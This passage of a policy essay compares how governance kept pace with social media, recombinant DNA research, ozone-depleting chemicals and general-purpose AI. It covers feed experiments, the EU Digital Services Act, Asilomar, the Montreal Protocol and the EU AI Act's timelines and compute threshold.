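In 2020 Meta worked with academics on larger experiments around the presidential election. In one experiment, with more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the ranked one. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. In another experiment, the researchers took about 23,000 Facebook users and cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of them. A third experiment removed reshared posts. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that neither of the last two changes reduced polarised attitudes.

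A related study paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. It included more than 35,000 users, many times more than the 2018 study, and found almost no effect on polarisation. The earlier finding may have been partly due to chance, or few Americans may still have been open to changing their opinions in 2020.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found stronger effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic acts. They moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. In the version that *Science* published in 2025, this changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.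 Americans' feelings had previously changed by that much over roughly three years, but nobody knows how long the effect in the experiments lasted.

The other experiment, published in 2026, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions, but those who switched away from it did not move back. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a likely reason. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed because people kept following them. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

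This asymmetry makes the results from 2020 less reassuring, because the Meta researchers only switched the ranking off. If years of ranked feeds had already changed whom people followed and what they believed, three months without ranking might not undo those changes. The experiments are good evidence that a chronological feed does not quickly reduce polarisation, but much weaker evidence about whether ranked feeds contributed to it.

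### What short experiments cannot show

An experiment that compares people who leave Facebook with people in the same society who stay will miss any effect the two groups share. Suppose a newspaper learns that angry headlines get more shares and rewrites all its headlines to match. People who have left Facebook still read the newspaper, or talk to friends who do, so both groups become angrier and the experiment shows no difference. Politicians who change how they speak to suit the feed would also affect both groups.

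Averages can also hide rare but dangerous reactions. If a million people see a false rumour about a murder and one in 10,000 joins a mob, the mob will have 100 people, enough to burn down a village. An experiment with 23,000 participants would include about two such people, who would barely change the group's average attitude. The participants in these experiments were also Americans who had agreed to take part, in a country with many other sources of news, so we can learn little from the results about Myanmar in 2017.

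Comparing whole places can sometimes give better evidence of social media's effects. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when online hostility to refugees was high, attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use, and that local internet failures weakened this link. But between 1996 and 2016, polarisation in the United States grew fastest among older people, who used the internet least. And over recent decades, polarisation fell in several countries where social media is just as common, including Germany and Sweden.

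Short-term changes to a feed usually have small effects on most Americans, and some kinds of content have larger ones, but the effect on a society over ten or twenty years is unknown. The evidence therefore doesn't prove that social media is harmless, and the fourth step of the chain, unintended harm, remains plausible but unproven. The third step is better supported, because public bodies clearly could not see the information they needed to settle whether social media does harm.

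### Depending on the company for evidence

The observational lag in this case comes largely from companies' control of the data. The academics in the 2020 project had the final say over what they published, and Meta did not pay them. But Meta employees handled the raw data, and the project's independent observer described the result as "independence by permission". Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the feed that the academics compared with the chronological one differed somewhat from Meta's usual feed.

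Companies can also withdraw researchers' access to data. Twitter used to give researchers free access to large numbers of posts. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how the company ended the programme after Elon Musk bought it and pointed rejected applicants towards paid options. Comparable access cost $5,000 a month or more. Piccardi and colleagues did not need the company's help because they used a browser extension to rearrange the feed on each volunteer's own computer, but this method gives no information about people who did not volunteer.

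Even official access may give a distorted picture. For *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) created artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post shown to these accounts, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. On Instagram, 49% of the posts were missing because the accounts that published them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content.

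Some of these posts had broken the platform's rules, so there were good reasons to take them down. But researchers need those posts to find out whether harmful posts reached millions of people before removal. The tools also left out most of the labels that show whether a platform had demoted a post or restricted its sharing.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, and its rules for the largest platforms took effect in 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, classes a service as very large if 10% of the EU's population use it each month. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate. They must also pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of a company's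 worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40 of the act deals most directly with the observational lag. Researchers who study systemic risks have had a right to publicly visible data since 2023. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also apply for internal data. The risks they study must concern the EU, and a UN inquiry like the one on Myanmar would still have no right to this data.

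For five months after the right to public data took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it was accepting 4.7% of them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The rest was for an inadequate archive of advertisements and for the blue check marks that X sold, which deceived users according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). The fine was the first under the act and came more than seven years after the mission on Myanmar had complained about missing data.

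X then promised free access and faster decisions. National regulators advised that its plan was insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X had six months from July 2026 to carry it out. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies* that no applicant in one researchers' register had received direct access from X. The company has appealed to the EU's courts, which could still weaken the rules.

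By December 2026 the Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and had fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two of the three, AliExpress and Temu, are online shops. Critics call the Commission too hesitant, and it replies that its decisions have to survive in court. It has also settled some cases by making a company's promises binding. In November Meta agreed to let users report illegal posts within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 it had required. But The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the investigation into how visible Facebook and Instagram make political content, part of proceedings that began in April 2024, was still open.

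The act leaves the first assessment of risk to the platforms, much as the FAA left certification work to Boeing. Auditors are supposed to check that assessment, but the platforms choose and pay them. Bekavac and Palmieri write that most audits have looked at procedures rather than results, and that X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round. But some auditors are stricter. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub's auditor rated the platform non-compliant on the protection of children for the second year in a row.

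Republicans in the US House of Representatives call the act censorship. A government that can tell platforms which risks to reduce could abuse that power, and Myanmar shows how dangerous it would be to trust every state with it. The objection is much weaker against Article 40, which lets outsiders study what a platform shows people but does not let anyone order a post removed. It is stronger against the broad duty to reduce harm to public debate, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm.

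The act's categories are also beginning to become outdated. In August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under the rules for very large services by classifying it as a search engine. Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT now includes search functions and that the act, which predates ChatGPT's release by a few weeks, has no category for AI services.

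## Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer, where rules came early

In the previous four cases, public bodies acted late, missed what they were supposed to see or gave up powers they already had. Those cases alone cannot show that outdated governance causes harm, because technologies with prompt rules might have turned out just as badly. Recombinant DNA and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer provide a comparison, since rules came earlier for both. Scientists warned about both in 1974, before anyone had shown that either had done damage. American rules for recombinant DNA research followed within two years, and an international treaty on the chemicals followed in 1987.

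### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues inserted foreign genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into *E. coli* bacteria, which copied the genes every time they divided. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that a laboratory worker might swallow bacteria carrying a gene from a tumour virus and pass them on to other people.

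Researchers raised the danger at a conference in June 1973, and Paul Berg of Stanford University then led a committee on it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and an international meeting. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria.

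Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven people who signed the request, so some of those asking for a delay had a lot to lose from it. It had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The observational lag was close to zero because the people who developed the technique reported its dangers themselves.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that the meeting was held to review the science and discuss how to deal with the hazards. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk.

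They had in mind both physical containment, which keeps bacteria inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which uses bacteria that scientists have weakened so that they die outside it. If a worker carries a weakened bacterium home, it should not survive for long, so an accident requires both precautions to fail.

The NIH, which pays for much of America's biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment.

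- P1 required ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added limits on who could enter while work was going on.
- P3 required lower air pressure than in the corridor, so that air flowed in and not out, and safety cabinets for risky steps.
- P4 required an isolated area with airlocks, sealed cabinets, and showers for everyone who left.

A researcher who wanted to put random fragments of mouse DNA into bacteria needed a P3 laboratory and a weakened strain. The guidelines banned a few experiments. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH money, although they were not law. The institutional lag, from the 1974 letter to this first enforceable step, was just under two years.

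### The Cambridge review board

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard University's plan for a laboratory for this research. Some Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and a local weekly newspaper had published an exposé. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) includes a recording of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, telling Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations. He added that most people in the room, himself included, were laypeople.

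Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this mix because he expected it to set members against each other. The eight members, none of them a molecular biologist, included a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer and a chairman who sold heating oil.

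After studying the question for several months, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some local additions. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* describes Vellucci as disappointed; he had asked the council to extend the ban by 90 days and got 30. The moratorium lasted seven months in all. In February 1977 the council made the board's proposals law (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Among other things, the law required each institution to write a manual of all its procedures for the work (Cambridge City Council, 1977).

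This is the clearest example of democratic control among the cases so far. Residents challenged a powerful university's decision, their elected council stopped the work, and ordinary citizens studied it before the council let it continue. It mattered that the council acted early, because nobody could have recalled a dangerous microbe after it had spread.

But the council had power only inside the city, so a scientist could have done the same experiment elsewhere. Harvard wanted the federal government to control the standards, largely because of its friction with the city, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s but passed none.

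### Why restraint held, and for how long

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and most of their leaders knew each other. A scientist who ignored the halt would have needed money, colleagues and a journal willing to publish the results. Public funding let the NIH enforce rules without a new law.

Commercial pressure was also weak. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* noted in 1975 that the techniques had found "no practical application" yet, although they were expected to be useful. A company with a product almost ready for sale would have had a much stronger reason to resist a delay.

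Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977 it emerged that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to copy the rat insulin gene, had used a plasmid before the NIH certified it. They said they had destroyed the material and started again. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that by November 1980 companies wanted to use recombinant DNA in manufacturing, and that the Cambridge council brought its board back to study this.

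By then the NIH had relaxed its guidelines, because the evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. When NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave them to mice, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

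The 1976 rules therefore probably prevented little harm, so this case is weak evidence that a governance gap would have been disastrous. It is better evidence that institutions can keep up with a new technology and that caution need not slow it much. Most of the research was delayed by months or a few years, and engineered bacteria were producing insulin for sale by 1982.

### Who chose the questions

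Critics of Asilomar object that scientists decided in advance what the meeting would cover. GMWatch (2025), a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the organisers excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, so the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the participants had not explicitly considered the research as a step towards engineering plants, animals and eventually people (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025).

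This criticism seems right about the meeting. The people who wrote the safety rules also wanted to do the experiments, and the NIH funded and supervised the research. The FAA's reliance on Boeing employees created a similar conflict of interest. But the narrow agenda probably helped participants reach agreement in four days. Biologists knew a lot about containing bacteria but had no special authority on whether anyone should alter human genes. The more serious failure was that no representative body took up the larger questions soon afterwards. Cambridge gave citizens a say, but mainly on whether the research was safe. The federal government later added more people from law, ethics and public health to the NIH's advisory committee.

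Fifty years later a broader group returned to Asilomar. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists artificial intelligence, biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms among the topics. The participants reached no single conclusion and instead wrote non-binding statements called "entreaties". Each needed at least 30 named supporters before publication, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the organisers published 27 of them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public.

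Before the meeting ended, civil society groups disputed its participants' right to speak for the public. In an open statement, which appears in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), they argued that scientists must not regulate themselves. Their case is stronger now than in 1975 because private companies have become much more important in biotechnology. The NIH could restrain scientists who depended on its grants, but it can't use grants to restrain a company with its own money.

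### The ozone hypothesis

Ozone in the stratosphere, many kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators since the 1930s, and later in spray cans, because CFCs did not burn, poison people or react with other substances. Rules on dangerous chemicals were designed for substances that did harm near the people who used them.

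In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). It then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂) and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

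The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, based on a theory that nobody had confirmed in the atmosphere. Other uses continued, and most other countries did much less. In March 1985, governments signed a framework treaty that committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit the chemicals.

Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley. Satellites had been recording it for years. Nobody had observed a value below 220 Dobson units before 1979, but NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the lowest reading as 194 in 1979, 173 in 1982 and 124 in 1985. Software had flagged the lowest satellite readings as possible errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British scientists published their findings.

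The forecasts had also failed to predict the hole, because they left out reactions on icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. Rowland and Molina had identified the right chemical but not where it would do the most damage. Governments would have acted too late if they had waited for a complete explanation.

### A treaty that can change without a new treaty

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Developed countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. That was far too little to let the ozone layer recover, but the protocol worked because its negotiators expected to revise it.

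Under the adjustment clause, governments can tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. They must first try to agree unanimously. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The new limit binds every member after about six months, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The Soviet Union had refused to give up a similar veto over atomic energy in 1946, but the stakes were lower here, and the protocol's members accepted losing theirs.

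In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used its adjustment clause to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical is harder, because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Expert panels supply the evidence for these decisions. One assesses the atmosphere, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its cost. *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026), from the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, describes how the scientific panel reports every three or four years and brings new problems to the governments' meetings. Governments make the decisions on the panels' advice, so the experts do not become guardians in Dahl's sense. The clause still has a democratic drawback, because it can bind a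 country to a limit that its parliament never approved. In practice, governments have changed the limits by consensus.

### Substitutes, producers and visible harm

A sceptic could say the ozone problem was easy to solve. If only a few companies made CFCs, they already had substitutes, and everyone could see the damage, even a badly designed treaty might have succeeded.

Substitutes explain part of the success. Spray cans could use other gases almost immediately, so the American ban of 1978 cost little. Substitutes for refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to find, and the prospect of regulation helped to bring about the ones that made later rules affordable. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when it thought further regulation was unlikely, and resumed it when the pressure returned.

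The small number of producers also helped. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of chemical companies made most of the rest. Governments could monitor factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators. The companies could also sell the replacements, so the phase-out threatened their products more than their business. In the 1970s DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they endangered health. In March 1988, after scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, it announced that it would stop.

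Visible harm only partly explains the ozone rules. The American ban came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The satellite pictures and the fear of skin cancer almost certainly put pressure on governments in 1987, and probably more when they tightened the limits in 1990. But governments also had to work out which limits to set and how to stop countries from cheating, and public fear could not guide those decisions.

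Governments copied much of the ozone approach for climate change, with a framework treaty, regular meetings and scientific assessments, but emissions kept rising for decades. Fossil fuels had far more producers and users than ozone-depleting chemicals, and replacing them cost much more. The comparison is imperfect, because the climate treaty, unlike the ozone treaty, has no clause that lets a majority tighten binding limits. Still, it suggests that good treaty design would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer if the industry had been less manageable.

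The protocol also helped create the conditions for its own success. It restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. Since the early 1990s, a fund has helped developing countries pay for the change. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Every country eventually ratified the protocol.

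### Recovery dates and new gaps

Members have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances. The danger was real, unlike the one biologists feared from microbes in 1974, and the effect of the rules can be measured in the atmosphere. The amount of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since it peaked around 2000, according to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued.

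The projected date for the ozone layer's recovery over Antarctica has since slipped to the 2070s, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which reports on the work of American government scientists. Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026) adds that this depends on countries continuing to follow the rules. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

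A single season doesn't show the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because unusually strong winds kept cold air over the pole. Paul Newman, NASA's longtime head of ozone research, told ABC that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak level. That would have made it roughly 10% to 20% larger.

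Even this treaty contains outdated assumptions. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% leaked. It estimates that this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The exemption is part of the protocol's definition of production, so ending it would probably require an amendment.

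Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase them down. The Montreal Protocol's members could deal with this new problem through the regular meetings, expert panels and fund they already had.

Outside measurements are important because countries report their own production. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell within about a year. In 2026 governments still faced an unexplained gap between reported emissions of another gas, HFC-23, and the amount scientists measured in the atmosphere. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO also warned that the world was losing its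 ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. Even a treaty with good rules could develop an observational lag if governments stop paying for instruments.

### Design and luck

People chose to halt the experiments before they had proof of danger, to attach safety conditions to grants, and to begin with strict rules they could later relax. The Cambridge council chose to give its citizens time. On ozone, governments chose the adjustment clause, the panels, the trade restrictions and the fund. Any of these measures could be copied for another technology, at least if governments and researchers agreed.

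It was luck that few laboratories were working on recombinant DNA in 1974 and that there was no product yet, and a few years later both conditions had begun to disappear. The laboratory bacteria also happened to be weak. With a more dangerous microbe, one careless experiment before the halt might have caused serious harm.

Fortunately, the ozone layer can recover once the chlorine is gone, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone. CFCs also spread through the whole atmosphere, so scientists in one country can detect production in another. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen considered what would have happened if industry had developed similar chemicals based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. He thought there would probably have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough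 to explain it.

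## The EU AI Act and the models it did not foresee

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, like the rules for recombinant DNA, began before anyone could point to a disaster. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, when few people outside the industry had used a language model. More than five years passed before the Commission could fine the companies that make such models. In the meantime, lawmakers added a new chapter and postponed much of the original proposal.

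### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) addressed the "risks of specific uses of AI" and sorted them into four levels. It treated AI much as EU law treats lifts and toys, where the maker decides what a product is for, meets the safety requirements for that purpose and then sells it.

- Unacceptable uses, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal.
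- High-risk uses would be legal after checks. They include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety parts of products such as medical devices.
- Limited-risk uses would carry a duty to be open. A chatbot's maker, for example, has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, would carry no new duties.

Two similar programs can therefore fall under very different rules. A program that ranks songs counts as minimal-risk, but one that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its maker must use suitable data, keep records and let a person oversee the results. For most high-risk uses, the Act again leaves it to the maker to check that the program complies.

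Regulating AI by its intended purpose made sense when most commercial systems did one job. It was also a reasonable way to write a law that would last, because a hiring program that discriminates against women does the same harm whatever technique it uses. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* called AI a "fast evolving family of technologies", so the drafters expected the techniques to change. But they guessed that every product would still have a purpose its maker could name in advance.

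### A product without a purpose

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same model can draft an email, rank job applicants and look for security flaws in a program, and its developer may never find out which of these a customer used it for.

The original proposal would have handled such a model badly in two ways. The developer could have claimed it had no duties because it intended no high-risk use. A small company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had all the duties, even though it had not chosen the training data and could not examine it. This is the third of Bennett Moses's four types of legal problem, in which the law gives a clear answer that defeats its own purpose. Some dangers also exist before anyone chooses a use. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, the public has reason to worry about who can get access to it, whatever use the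 developer intended.

Officials could have foreseen this. Ten months before the proposal, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could write, translate and answer questions. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, then chairing the talks between member states, suggested an article that would have left general-purpose systems mostly outside the law. The officials who wrote it had noticed these systems a year before the general public did, but they underestimated them.

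### From ChatGPT to enforcement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of large models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, partly to protect European start-ups. In December, negotiators agreed to cover these models in a separate chapter. The Act therefore sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

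| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on unacceptable uses apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
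| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |

Oddly, the chapter on general-purpose AI models, which was not in the original proposal, has applied since 2025, while the high-risk duties central to that proposal will be the last to apply.

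All makers of general-purpose models must document them, explain the models' capabilities and limits to the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do damage across society. Their makers must test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, protect them from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it.

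The first binding duties took effect about two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* reports that makers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Other laws applied in the meantime, and in spring 2023 the Italian privacy regulator used a 2016 data protection law to get ChatGPT taken offline in Italy for about four weeks.

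### Nearly ten doublings

A measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives one indication of how far the technology moved during this process. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

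METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and could enforce its chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, 1,929 days later.

1,929 ÷ 196 ≈ 9.8 doublings, and 2^9.8 ≈ 900

At that rate, a horizon of five seconds would have grown to about 75 minutes. Around six of the doublings came before the Act entered into force in August 2024. Nearly four, more than a third of the total, came during the transition periods that followed, when the text was finished and companies were waiting for it to apply.

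The real growth was probably faster, because the same METR table gives a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. Recent values are uncertain, however, because METR has too few very long tasks to measure the best models well, and it calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In spring 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In March 2026 METR also corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to a quarter, or only about a third of one doubling.

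A model's danger does not rise in proportion to its time horizon. A model that can do a day of routine programming may be harmless, while one short answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious could be very dangerous. The risk also depends on what the model can access, who is using it and how well its safeguards work. A 50% success rate is far too low for many jobs, including criminal ones.

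The Act also did not become 900 times more outdated, since its rules on hiring software do not need rewriting each time models become able to do longer tasks. But models have gone from producing a few sentences to working through long projects with software tools, and a law designed around the first kind of system probably suits the second less well.

### A threshold that can age

Article 51 of the Act sets out how to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 300 years to do that many, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

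By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stays under the threshold. Training the same model on twice as much text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold.

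This number is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the model yet. But it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites estimates that this computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms need about a third as much computation each year for the same result.

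If both trends have continued since negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, then by December 2026 a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 4 × 10²³, far below the threshold. The largest training runs would have grown by a factor of 60 to 125, so the threshold would also cover models well behind the most advanced ones. Whether it should go down or up depends on its purpose. If a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computation to reach, but if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, it should rise as their training runs grow.

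Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated and gave the Commission two ways to respond. It must change the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and can do so through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. It can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. These powers resemble the adjustment clause in the Montreal Protocol and have a similar limit, because a delegated act can update a number or a list, but creating a new category of duties requires a new law.

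### The amendment of 2026

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were the first that needed changing, because preparations for applying them fell behind schedule. Advances in AI had little to do with it. The Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and good data, and leaves the technical details to standards bodies. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the first of these standards appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Several countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

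In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the member states followed on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied.

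It moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates will stand even if the standards are late again. Most high-risk systems that go on sale before the new dates will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A recruitment program first sold in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, which the original timetable would not have allowed.

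The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also loosens some rules. Fewer systems now count as safety components, and companies must support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it.

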